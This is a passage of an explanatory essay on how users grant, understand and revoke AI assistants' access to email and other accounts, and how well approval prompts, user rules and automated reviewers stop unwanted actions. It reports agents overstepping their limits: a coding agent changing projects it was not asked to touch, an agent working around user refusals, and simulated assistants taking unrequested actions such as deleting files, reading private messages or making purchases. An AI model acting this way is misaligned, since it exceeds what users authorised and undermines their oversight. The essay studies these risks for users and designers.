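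Google has something similar to automatic reset. According to its OAuth documentation, a refresh token can stop working after six months without use. But the software's own activity counts as use, so an assistant that checks for new mail every morning would keep its token valid for years, even if nobody read the results.

Users can also find it harder than it should be to end access themselves. Zhang and Wang examined 18 web agents in a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, options for revoking access were sometimes missing or deceptive, and permissions weren't detailed enough. Zhang and Wang also found a gap between the permissions users choose while interacting with an agent and the broader ones that take effect in the system. For example, a user who switches off a connector for one conversation may believe they have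 disconnected the account when its token still works. The folder access that persisted in old Cowork sessions is a similar failure outside the browser.

For Claude's Gmail connector, at least, users can withdraw access in two ways. They can choose "Disconnect" in Claude's settings, which Anthropic says removes access immediately, or they can delete the connection to Claude in their Google account. The second is safer for anyone who has lost confidence in an assistant, because Google enforces it whatever the assistant's maker does.

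Neither route deletes what the assistant has already read. Anthropic keeps retrieved emails with the chat where Claude used them, so the user has to delete the chat as well. The company says it doesn't train models on data from the Google connectors. But if a consumer has allowed training on their chats, it may train on Claude's answers, including any email details they repeat. Someone who wants to undo a connection completely therefore has to revoke the token, delete the chats and check the training setting separately.

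Revoking access takes longer when an assistant uses many services. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) points out that the standard method revokes tokens one at a time and can't cancel access that one system has passed on to others. Suppose an assistant has helped a user plan a move and holds tokens for their email, bank, calendar and removals company. When the move is over, the user has to find and end each connection. Chen and Su, who work for China Mobile, propose a way to revoke all of an agent's access at once. Services would have to adopt something like it before users saw any benefit. The draft dates from April and had an expiry date of October 29.

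Assistant makers could copy Android's automatic reset without waiting for a standard. If a user hadn't asked for anything from Google Drive in three months, the assistant could disconnect Drive and offer to reconnect it the next time a task needed a file. Someone who uses Drive only for their annual tax return would have to spend a minute signing in again. Android can judge by whether someone opens an app, but an assistant would have to track the use of each connector separately, because a person may talk to Claude every day and have forgotten that it can read their files.

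### Where the comparison with phones fails

A phone app's code is mostly fixed between updates, so a chess app that can read contacts generally uses them the same way until its next version. This allowed Stowaway to list every system function in an app and identify permissions that no part of the code would ever use.

Part of an assistant can be checked in this way, because a connector's tools form a list and anyone can compare July's five tools with December's 24. An assistant's software could make this comparison automatically and stop to ask the user when a tool that sends, shares or deletes appears. This would be sensible, particularly for connectors that other companies run. Anthropic warns beneath the Gmail tools in its directory that it doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that the tools won't change.

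But if only unused permissions count as excess, a product can become less over-privileged by gaining new abilities. Claude's permission to send email was surplus until August 18, when the connector gained a tool that used it. By the standard that Felt and colleagues applied to Android apps, that change made the connector less over-privileged.

The bigger difference is that an assistant chooses new uses for the same tools every day. Someone might connect Gmail in March so that Claude can summarize newsletters, then ask in June, "Why am I always short of money?" Claude might search for bank alerts, pharmacy receipts and letters from a divorce lawyer, without any update or change in permissions. The user asked the question and may be glad of a thorough answer, but they never decided that the lawyer's letters should be part of it. A more capable model could also use the same access to find connections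 between those messages that its predecessor missed.

The IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft from July, notes that OAuth's usual consent process mainly assumes a user who is present and approves a fixed set of scopes in advance. Users can tell a fair amount from those scopes about what a phone app will do, but much less about what an assistant will do.

Whether an assistant is over-privileged therefore depends on which tasks its access is compared with. Nearly all of a whole-mailbox grant is excess for summarizing one newsletter, but little of it is certain to go unused across everything the user might someday ask. Counting permissions was adequate for research on phones. For assistants, it would probably be more informative to record how many messages each task opened and how many of those it needed.

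## Whether users understand what they grant

Users can object to access that is too broad, or that has grown, only if they understand what they granted. That involves several separate things, and a person can manage one without the others. For someone who connects Gmail to an assistant, a researcher could test each part with a different question:

| Part of understanding | A question that would test it |
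|---|---|
| Noticing the request | "What did the last screen ask you to allow?" |
| Knowing what it permits | "Can the assistant now send email as you?" |
| Foreseeing its use | "Might it read your bank alerts to answer a question about money?" |
| Remembering that it stands | Six months later: "Which companies can read your mail?" |

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), led by the same researcher as the Stowaway project, uses a similar breakdown. It follows a model of how people process warnings, in which a failure at one step makes the later steps irrelevant. For example, better wording can't help someone who never saw the screen.

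Most of the evidence comes from phones and Google accounts, because researchers have only begun to study how people understand assistants.

### The list before installation

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others use their own phones. They told the 25 that the study was about how people choose and use apps, without mentioning security. Each of the 25 had to install a coupon app and then describe the permissions page they had just passed.

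Of the 24 observed people whose results counted, four had looked at the permissions. Another ten knew the page listed permissions but hadn't looked. The remaining ten had never noticed them, including two who thought the page contained legal terms. In the online survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app, almost the same share as in the observed group. This agreement makes the result more believable because the researchers recruited the two groups differently.

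The survey also showed each person three permission warnings and had them pick what each one allowed from a list of choices. Only eight of 302 people got all three right. This understates what people understood, because an answer counted as correct only if it included every right choice and no wrong ones. About 53% of answers included at least one right choice.

Android's layout caused some of the mistakes. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls. The researchers also wrongly assumed, when they wrote the camera question, that an app with this permission couldn't see existing photos. They later discovered that every app could view and edit the photo library without any permission.

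### Accesses that people didn't expect

Someone who reads a permission correctly may still not foresee when an app will use it. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded each time an app used a permission and occasionally took a screenshot when an app used a sensitive one.

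The phones logged 27 million requests, about three-quarters of them when the user had no sign that the app was running. Many were trivial, such as checking for an internet connection. But apps also obtained each person's location an average of more than 4,600 times a day, mostly while the apps weren't visible. Android's GPS icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests, because apps usually got the location in ways that didn't trigger it.

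At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots and guessed from five options what the app had been accessing. They were right 44% of the time for apps they could see and 29% for apps in the background, compared with 20% for random guessing. After learning the answer, 30 of the 36 said they would have blocked at least one request, and overall they would have blocked 35% of the requests with screenshots. The most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data. For example, one participant couldn't see why an alarm clock needed their location.

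The 35% probably overstates what people would block in practice, because saying in a survey that they would have blocked a request doesn't break an app. When Bonné and colleagues later studied people answering real prompts, participants refused 16%. Wijesekera and colleagues also note that their own participants may have been wrong about what an app needed, and might have allowed more if someone had explained it. Even so, the guesses are good evidence that people couldn't tell what their apps were doing.

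The study also gives a reason to doubt that a single prompt at first use is enough. A user may reasonably share their location with an app while looking at a map, then be surprised that it keeps checking after they put the phone away. Prompting every time would be worse, because apps used the most sensitive permissions about once every 20 seconds.

### What runtime prompts improved

When Android 6 replaced the install-time permission list with runtime prompts, it solved much of the problem of people not noticing permission requests. People can scroll past a list, but they have to answer a prompt before they can continue, and what they were just doing often hints at why the app is asking. It has proved harder to help people understand what their answer permits.

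Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, showed 359 people permission prompts from Android and iOS and asked what an app could do if the user agreed. Each person answered questions about four prompts, and 6.1% got everything right. Again, the headline figure is harsh. Someone with an even chance on each question would get all four right about 6% of the time. The results for individual Android prompts are more informative:

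| What the Android prompt asked for | Fully correct answers | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 80.5% | 13% thought the app could make phone calls |
| Taking pictures and recording video | 55.7% | 41% thought the app could also see existing pictures |
| Making and managing phone calls | 10.3% | 76% didn't know the app could read the phone's unique ID |
| Contacts | 8.3% | Two-thirds didn't know the app could add new contacts |

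People made mistakes in both directions, so they sometimes feared things an app couldn't do and sometimes missed things it could.

Shen and colleagues conclude that people understand broad permissions less well than narrow ones. The correlation they report isn't statistically significant, and it comes partly from the test itself, because a question about a broad permission has more boxes to tick. But users face roughly the same difficulty with a broad scope such as `gmail.modify`, since someone who overlooks one of its powers doesn't know everything they have allowed.

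Understanding improved most clearly on background use. By the time of the survey, iOS let users share their location either always or only while using the app. Shown that choice, about 83% of iPhone users understood that "always" included times when the app was in the background. A 2013 study had found that only 17% of people knew background apps could have the same powers as apps on the screen. The two studies asked somewhat different questions, but a gap this large suggests that people can learn from a prompt that makes them choose between two clear alternatives.

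Several problems remained:

- **Who is speaking.** On iPhones, the developer writes the sentence that explains why an app wants access. More than half of iPhone users (54.7%) thought Apple's system had written it or didn't know.
- **Apps that never asked.** Android let older apps keep the install-time list, even on newer phones. In data from 4,636 phones, 61.8% had at least one such app, and 38.3% of surveyed Android users wrongly expected an app like this to ask again later. Google has since tightened its rules for these apps.
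- **Looking again.** Of 20 people whom Shen and colleagues interviewed, 16 could find the permission settings, but only two checked them regularly. Five quickly noticed something unexpected when the researchers had them look, including one who asked why WhatsApp had their location.

Better understanding seems to change some decisions slightly. In a second survey, of 1,200 people, 58% of Android users who understood the calendar permission allowed a ride-sharing app to have it, compared with 66% of those who misunderstood it. Three of the six such comparisons showed a significant difference. In all three, people who understood the permission were less likely to grant it, though most still did.

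### Forgotten access to Google accounts

The best evidence on whether users remember what they granted concerns third-party access to Google accounts, the kind of access Claude or ChatGPT needs to read Gmail. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) first surveyed 432 people about whether they had ever given an outside app such access. Then 214 of them installed a browser extension that read Google's list of their connected apps, so the researchers could compare their answers with the list.

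Of the people who had said "no" or "unsure", 95 returned for the second part, and 52 of them had in fact connected at least one app. The 143 participants with connected apps had six on average, and one had 49. The researchers asked each of them about as many as three of their apps. A third didn't remember authorizing at least one of these, and about half hadn't known that at least one could access data in their account.

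People remembered their oldest app slightly more often than their newest, probably because they still used it. The passage of time therefore doesn't seem to explain why people forgot apps.

Many people were surprised that deleting an app from their phone hadn't ended its access to their Google account. Assistant users seem likely to make the same mistake. Someone who deletes the Claude app, for example, may assume they have disconnected Gmail. People were also surprised by how much access they had granted. One hadn't known that Quora, a question-and-answer site, could see and download their contacts.

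After looking at the list, 43% of those with connected apps wanted to remove at least one. The odds that someone wanted to keep an app were about six times higher if they had used it in the past month. Of the 214 participants, 27 wanted to withdraw a particular permission, such as Dropbox's access to their contacts, and keep the rest, but Google's page only allowed them to remove an app completely. About 80% of people with connected apps said they rarely or never reviewed them.

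**People worried more about sharing "personal info" than email.** They were most concerned about a permission to see "your personal info" and least concerned about one to modify their calendar. A mailbox usually contains far more about a person than their profile does, but this ranking isn't necessarily a mistake. People could see why an email app needed email, but many couldn't see why a game needed personal details, and the phrase "personal info" doesn't specify which details it covers.

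Some participants also trusted an app because they trusted Google. One said it "must be okay since it partnered with Google", although there was no partnership. Their trust had some basis, because Google verifies apps that request sensitive scopes. But that review doesn't assess whether users need the app or will remember connecting it, and a consent page with Google's name at the top may reassure people more than it should.

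The sample was fairly young, and participants in a privacy study may exaggerate how careful they are or intend to be. Balash and colleagues therefore treat some answers about what people reviewed or would remove as upper limits. This doesn't weaken the comparison between people's memory and Google's list, which if anything understates how often people forget.

### What programmers know about their agents

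The most detailed study of whether users understand what they grant to current AI products is about programmers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 others. The interviewees used tools such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot.

In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agent did, and 0.9% said they didn't understand it at all. In the interviews, where people had to explain themselves, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the two groups answered in different formats, but self-ratings on a form are weak evidence of understanding. Even in the more confident survey group, 62.6% said they doubted whether agents did what they claimed to be doing.

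The practitioners mostly understood what they could see, and one interviewee said they understood "only observable things". About three-quarters of those surveyed checked the agent's changes by hand, and two-thirds looked at its logs or displayed reasoning. They were much less sure how an agent decided when to ask permission, what happened to their data, or what the additional agents it started in the background were doing.

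Their accounts also show that a person can know exactly what a permission covers and still not foresee how an agent will use it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several requests while fixing a bug with Codex. The agent then stopped asking and tried another approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it respected those refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that an agent may legitimately look for an alternative after a refusal. But refusing one command doesn't show whether the user objected to that command or to the whole idea.

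Programmers have several advantages in understanding what they grant. They can read a command, and their tools show each changed line and usually let them restore the old version. They are also frequent users, and 14 of the 18 interviewees used these products daily. By contrast, someone who asks an assistant to sort out a billing dispute may see only a paragraph at the end, with no list of the 30 emails it opened.

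Consumers may be better at judging a single visible action, because they rarely have to evaluate a shell command, but they are probably worse at knowing what an assistant has read or could do later.

Among the practitioners who answered the permission questions, 58.9% said they would never let an agent have email or other personal information. A coding agent rarely needs those, so these respondents wouldn't necessarily refuse a Gmail connector. But their answers suggest that people who know these tools well don't regard access to a mailbox as routine.

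### Ordinary users and their assistants

Users were confused about who receives their data even before the current assistants existed. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) found that many Alexa users didn't know that outside companies could build skills or receive what users said to those skills. Frequent users were even worse at telling Amazon's own features from other companies' skills. Experience evidently doesn't teach people the difference when both speak in the same voice.

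Studies of newer products mostly ask people to describe how they think an assistant works:

- **What the assistant is doing.** Participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) had trouble understanding what agents did and why. Operator, OpenAI's browser-based agent, repeatedly asked people who wanted slides to take over and sign in to Google Slides, which they hadn't expected.
- **What it collects.** Many people whom the researchers interviewed for *PrivWeb* (2025) had no clear idea what data web agents collected or shared. One felt that such an agent could take all the information in the browser, which isn't a bad guess for an assistant that works in a signed-in session.
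- **What it remembers.** In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), people with and without technical backgrounds admitted that they didn't know how an assistant's memory worked. One wasn't sure that it had a memory at all.

These interviews help identify misunderstandings but can't show how common they are. The interviewers also didn't ask about a particular grant. Other recent work tests designs that no company has shipped. Yan's experiment used a simulated assistant, and *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) collected ratings from 16 people who tried a prototype for MCP permission prompts.

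No published study seems to have directly tested whether people understand the consent flow of a current consumer assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It is therefore unknown what share of Claude users know that the Gmail connector can send email, or what share of Gemini users realize that connecting their calendar also connects their mailbox. The phone studies make it likely that both shares are low.

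Such a study wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could watch people connect a test account, ask them what the assistant can now do, and ask three months later whether the account is still connected. They would also have to test the product themselves to establish the right answers, because help pages can be out of date, as one of Anthropic's was about sending Gmail messages.

Assistant makers can't tell whether users understand what they grant by counting how many click "Allow". *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), a randomized experiment, checked whether people had understood a privacy policy. Among participants who could agree regardless of their score, 96.9% of those who passed the check and 97.3% of those who failed it consented.

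### Whether good defaults would be enough

One reply is that people shouldn't have to understand scopes. Most drivers rely on safely designed brakes without knowing how they work, and bank customers rely on being able to reverse a bad charge without studying the payment network. An assistant with cautious defaults and a good undo button could similarly protect people who never read a consent page, which on this evidence is most people.

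The reply is right about a lot of what assistants do. If an assistant puts a newsletter in the wrong folder, the user can move it back, so explaining labels first would waste their attention. Wijesekera and colleagues draw on an earlier proposal by Felt and others to grant most Android permissions automatically and use prompts for only 16% of them. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners cared about whether they could reverse an action, and suggest including this information in permission prompts.

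The actions that people most need to understand are often the ones they can't undo. Wijesekera and colleagues make this point about location, because a user can stop an app from tracking them in the future but can't take back what it has already learned. Users also can't take back an email that an assistant sends to their employer, or a medical detail that it enters on a website. Even a trashed message is recoverable only if the user notices that it's missing before the service permanently deletes it.

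It is also hard to choose one default that suits everybody. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked 203 people in the United States what they would share with an imagined future assistant. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, there were few items that nearly everyone would allow or nearly everyone would refuse, and the same person might share their location for one purpose but not another. Some people also object to being opted in, whatever the setting. In one of the comments about AI agents in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), the commenter asks why the AI features were on by default.

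A more promising version would let the system learn when to ask. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes that a phone stop asking once it has learned that a user is comfortable with an app's access in certain circumstances, and ask again when those circumstances change. On a phone, signs of a change include which app is on the screen and whether the app requesting data is visible. For an assistant, the important change is usually in the task. Someone who lets Claude search their mail for newsletters might want to be asked before it opens messages from a divorce lawyer. Software would have to recognize that difference, and a model could get it wrong.

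Defaults can also change after users have come to rely on them, as when Anthropic made Auto mode the default on most paid plans. A user who never understood the old default is unlikely to notice the new one. Felt and colleagues suggested that the minority who understood permissions could warn everyone else through app reviews, which 22 of their 25 observed participants read. Journalists already do some of this for assistants, as when Windows Latest's questions led Microsoft to document its consent step for folders. Public warnings can help with problems that affect every user, but they can't tell a particular user that a connector they have forgotten still reads their mail.

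Automatic expiry, like Android's permission reset for unused apps, would probably address forgotten access better than any explanation, because it protects people even if they don't remember what they connected. Balash and colleagues suggest expiry for Google accounts, and 91% of their participants wanted to reapprove apps at least once a year. Stated preferences are an imperfect guide, since 53% also wanted apps to ask every time, which would make a calendar app too tedious to use.

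## Whether approvals and rules stop unwanted actions

Asking every time would also protect people less than they might expect. In an experiment by Yan, people who were asked to approve each action of a simulated assistant approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond their request. People who wrote their own rules in advance allowed even more of these actions.

### One simulated day under three kinds of control

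In early August 2026, 113 participants in Yan's study, none of whom worked in the software industry, each spent about 11 minutes supervising an assistant through a scripted day. The assistant sorted out email and a calendar in the morning, got the user to the airport in the afternoon, and finished the trip plans in the evening.

Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions that might look helpful but that nobody had asked for.

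The participants worked under one of three designs:

- **Approval of every action.** The user allowed or refused all 18.
- **Automatic review.** A model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user.
- **The user's own rules.** Before the day began, the user chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

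Everyone saw the same plain description of an action, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setup |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated the gap between rules and per-action approval at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), or about 1.4 more overreach actions per person, out of seven, under rules. Completion of the necessary actions stayed high in all three groups, so the people who approved each action did not get their better result by refusing everything.

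Rules reduced the number of prompts, but total time didn't reliably fall, because people first had to set the rules. Yan expects the savings to add up over more days, since setup happens only once. That seems right, though people would presumably also spend some time changing rules that didn't work.

### Most of the rules said "ask"

The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so only 26 rules settled anything in advance. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

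The 35 people faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and their "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the user, who approved 133. Users had therefore manually approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran, after seeing a description of each.

The people writing these rules could not know in advance which actions the assistant would need to take, so it would be unfair to call them careless. "Never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions, and a rule against deleting anything would have stopped the assistant from trashing a promotional email, which the task required. The exception was private information, where every action was overreach. A "never" rule there would not have blocked any necessary actions, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

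What needs explaining is why this group approved so much when the prompts came:

| Overreach action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved under automatic review | Approved after an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
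| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

If the rules group had answered its prompts as the first group did, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the first group blocked. So the rules group's weaker protection came almost entirely from how it answered prompts.

Approval rates may differ partly because people strongly opposed to an assistant reading their messages could choose "never" and would then see no prompt about it. But this can't explain why the rules group blocked less overall, because the total includes everything that "never" rules stopped. People may have felt that setting rules had already made them safe, but the data can't confirm this. The rules group did spend less time on each prompt, about nine seconds compared with 12 under automatic review,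 but more of its prompts concerned ordinary, necessary actions, which are quicker to judge.

"Overreach" here means an action the task didn't require, though the user may still have wanted it. A traveler who accepts an assistant's suggestion of $12 insurance may simply want it. I put more weight on a smaller result. Before the task, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar cases. In the rules group, 56 prompts concerned overreach that the person had earlier said an assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have had good reasons to reconsider, but the result suggests that a preference stated in advance offers limited protection if the person can waive it with one click.

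Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys would probably not notice the difference.

### How far to trust the result

Participants weren't risking their own money or email, which could bias the result in either direction. People may approve actions more freely when a mistake won't harm them, but they may also pay closer attention for 11 minutes in a study than they would in everyday use.

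The assignment to groups wasn't fully random either, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group, to bring its size closer to the others. In the original random sample, the gaps were somewhat larger, at 25.0 points against per-action approval and 19.0 against automatic review. This suggests that the later recruits didn't create the gaps, although the rules group then had only 16 people.

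The adjusted gap between rules and automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for testing several differences at once (p = 0.068). The gap between rules and per-action approval remained statistically significant after the same correction.

The experiment didn't test whether automatic review catches overreach. Yan had the model make its decisions before the study, and it flagged all seven overreach actions for every participant. The 53.9% therefore measures how often people refused when every overreach action was flagged. If a reviewer missed 17% of such actions, as Anthropic's did on real cases from its coding tool, and people refused the rest at the same rate, the share blocked would fall to about 45%. The share would be much lower on deliberately ambiguous requests, where Ji and colleagues found far more misses.

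The researcher had already decided which category each action belonged to, which gave the rules an advantage they wouldn't have in a product. A real assistant would have to work out that a tool called something like `update_record` can delete things. Yan built a classifier for this and simulated "never" rules for different kinds of action. It failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the missed tools to 11% but raised the wrongly stopped ones to 7%. The test set included many difficult tools on purpose, but Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

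### What happens when prompts become familiar

An 11-minute session is too short to show how people respond to their five-hundredth approval prompt. Research on habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more it is repeated, gives a better idea.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) followed 102 students for three working weeks. Each day, the students had to install and rank three apps on their own Android phones from what they believed was an independent app store. Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students not to install anything that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students first had to pass a quiz on these four permissions, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit for too many violations.

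Participants rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 64% by the end. Misunderstanding can't be the main reason for the drop, since they knew exactly which permissions to look for, unlike many people in the phone comprehension studies.

The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, but their attention still slipped within three weeks. This weakens a common defense of approval prompts in consumer assistants, that people see too few of them to grow tired of them. However, the students were ranking unfamiliar apps for a course, and they may have cared less than someone whose assistant is emailing their employer.

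About half the students saw a warning whose appearance kept changing, sometimes with animation. Their rejection rate fell only to 76%, compared with 55% for students who always saw the same design. People also rejected more forbidden apps after a break of a day or more. In line with these results, *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes brain scans in which neural responses weaken as people see a warning again. Assistant makers could easily vary their prompts in the same way, at least those about sending, spending and deleting.

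Reports from real use suggest that many people stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that work with files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the agent acted without individual approval, for example because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything. In 31, the prompt included too little information. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for instance, approves whatever that file contains. A consumer prompt such as "Share this document?" could be just as uninformative if it left out the recipient. Incident reports can't show how often prompts work.

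If each prompt makes people a little less attentive to the next, adding prompts should eventually reduce protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) finds this pattern in a simulation of a reviewer who tires. The study used 125 actions by coding agents, with language models playing the part of people, so it doesn't show where the turning point is for a human. The paper also points out that approving actions one at a time can miss a dangerous sequence. For example, reading a bank statement and editing a shared document may each look fine, even if the assistant is copying the statement into the document.

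### Asking partway through

If users' attention is limited, an assistant could ask them to check its work at the moments when a check is most useful. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate those moments for multi-step tasks.

They first watched eight people use existing products, including Manus and ChatGPT's agent, and repeatedly saw the same routine. People looked at the final result, searched back through the steps for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything after that point. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the agent's work.

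An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Checking every step takes too long, but checking only at the end can mean redoing nearly all the work.

Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected time between one check and the next. If the user has verified step *i* and every later step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the first error comes at step *m* is *p*^(*m*−*i*−1) × (1 − *p*). For each possible *m*, the model adds up the time needed to find the error, correct it and redo the later steps, and weights the total by that chance. It then adds the time the check itself takes. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to pick the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. The actual model lets *p* differ between steps, so it places checks more often where mistakes are more likely.

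In a test of the schedule, 48 people from a university community supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checks during the task cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. Nearly all of the benefit came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% longer.

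This is good evidence that a question early in a task is more useful than one near the end. For the woman planning a picnic, confirming the date and the park before the assistant writes the invitations would prevent the most wasted work. The study measured time, though, so it provides little evidence about whether checks stop actions that the user never authorized. In its model, a person who checks always notices any mistake. But in the first, small study, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials, and Vance's students missed more as the weeks went on.

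Zhou and colleagues' model also assumes that the agent can redo any mistake, which isn't true of a sent email. They acknowledge this and suggest that future versions include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. They also assume that the agent gets 87.5% to 93% of steps right, which is probably too low for current assistants on simple tasks. If so, following the model would mean fewer checks and less time saved.

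### Predicting what the user would say

Another way to reduce prompts is to have software answer them as the user would. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* is the most detailed attempt. Wu and colleagues gave each of their 203 participants 20 imagined requests to an assistant. For each piece of data involved, participants chose to always share it, share it once, refuse once or never share it. A quarter of the requests included data that the task didn't need.

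Almost all participants (97.0%) shared something unnecessary at least once, and 91.1% withheld something the task required at least once. Oversharing was more common. When participants wrongly thought a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Even when they correctly identified it as unnecessary, they shared it about 38% of the time. They were more careful with sensitive information, and sometimes withheld data the task needed. For example, they withheld passport details 54% of the time.

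The researchers then built a model that predicted these choices correctly 85.1% of the time. It uses a language model to analyze a person's earlier decisions and combines this with the choices of similar people, as shops do when they recommend products.

If an assistant faced 20 such decisions in a day, the person would allow about 13.9 of them, based on the approval rate of about 69% in the test data. The model would grant 11.8 of those 13.9, since its recall was 85.2%. Its precision was 92.8%, meaning that this share of its grants matched what the person wanted. It would therefore grant about 12.7 requests in total, including 0.9 that the person would have refused.

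| | User would allow | User would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model allows | 11.8 | 0.9 (wrong grants) |
| Model refuses | 2.1 (wrong refusals) | 5.2 |

So the user would get about two wrong refusals and one wrong grant a day, or more than 300 wrong grants a year. A wrong refusal is mostly an annoyance, because the assistant can ask the user or the task stalls, but a wrong grant can send the user's medical details to a company they would have refused.

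The model needs some of a person's past decisions to be more accurate than a program that allows every request. Without any, its accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 69% for such a program, but decisions from just one to four earlier requests raised it to 77.7%. Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because it counts wrong grants and wrong refusals equally. The program that allows everything would make about six wrong grants a day, while the model without past decisions would make about two, along with nearly five wrong refusals.

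The model could also answer only when its confidence is high. At a strict setting, it answered only 25.9% of requests and got 94.4% of those right. For a user who faces 20 decisions a day, it would handle about five, leave the other 15 to the user, and make roughly two mistakes a week. This might still be useful, but it wouldn't end approval fatigue.

It was also correct on only 59.1% of decisions about payment details, where people need an assistant to get things right. It refused 87.5% of those that the user would have allowed, so an assistant that relied on it to buy things would often stop at the checkout. Accuracy also varied widely between people, averaging 97.6% for the fifth it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst.

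The 85.1% probably also overstates the model's performance because Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always" and "never" answers. For data that the task needed, those made up less than half of all answers, because people mostly preferred to decide again next time. The model therefore didn't have to predict the cases where people were least willing to commit. The same reluctance led to the many "ask" rules in Yan's study.

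A deeper problem is that the model learns what people allow, including data they share out of misplaced trust. In a product, it would also learn from people clicking "Allow" just to dismiss a prompt. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. If so, a system trained on approvals could start approving similar requests without asking the user.

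### Turning one answer into a rule

An assistant could suggest a rule based on what the user has just decided, a middle option between predicting answers and making users write rules. Yan describes a user who repeatedly approves messages to the same person. The assistant could offer to allow future messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients. This would avoid the experiment's broad categories, and the user would still have to confirm the rule.

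In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing designs like this. They tested six permission assistants, which involve the user in different ways, in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, that help from a model could reduce the user's mental effort, and that no design was best in every situation. One of the six assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary, the tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

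Brigham and colleagues explain the value of user input with an email that asks the assistant to forward details of a family reunion. Sometimes only the user knows whether the sender is a relative, and accurately predicting past choices would not settle the question.

With simulated users, researchers can test many designs under identical conditions, which would be slow and expensive with people. These simulations can show that a design fails if users tire, but researchers have to assume how quickly real users tire and how well they understand a suggested rule.

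### What only real accounts could show

Danger was far more common in all of these experiments than it is in ordinary life. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, and about a third of the warnings shown to students in Vance et al. listed a forbidden permission. If one prompt in 500 from a real assistant concerned something the user would regret, a user who saw five prompts a day would meet a bad one about every 100 days, after clicking through hundreds of harmless ones. Nobody knows how many people would notice the bad one.

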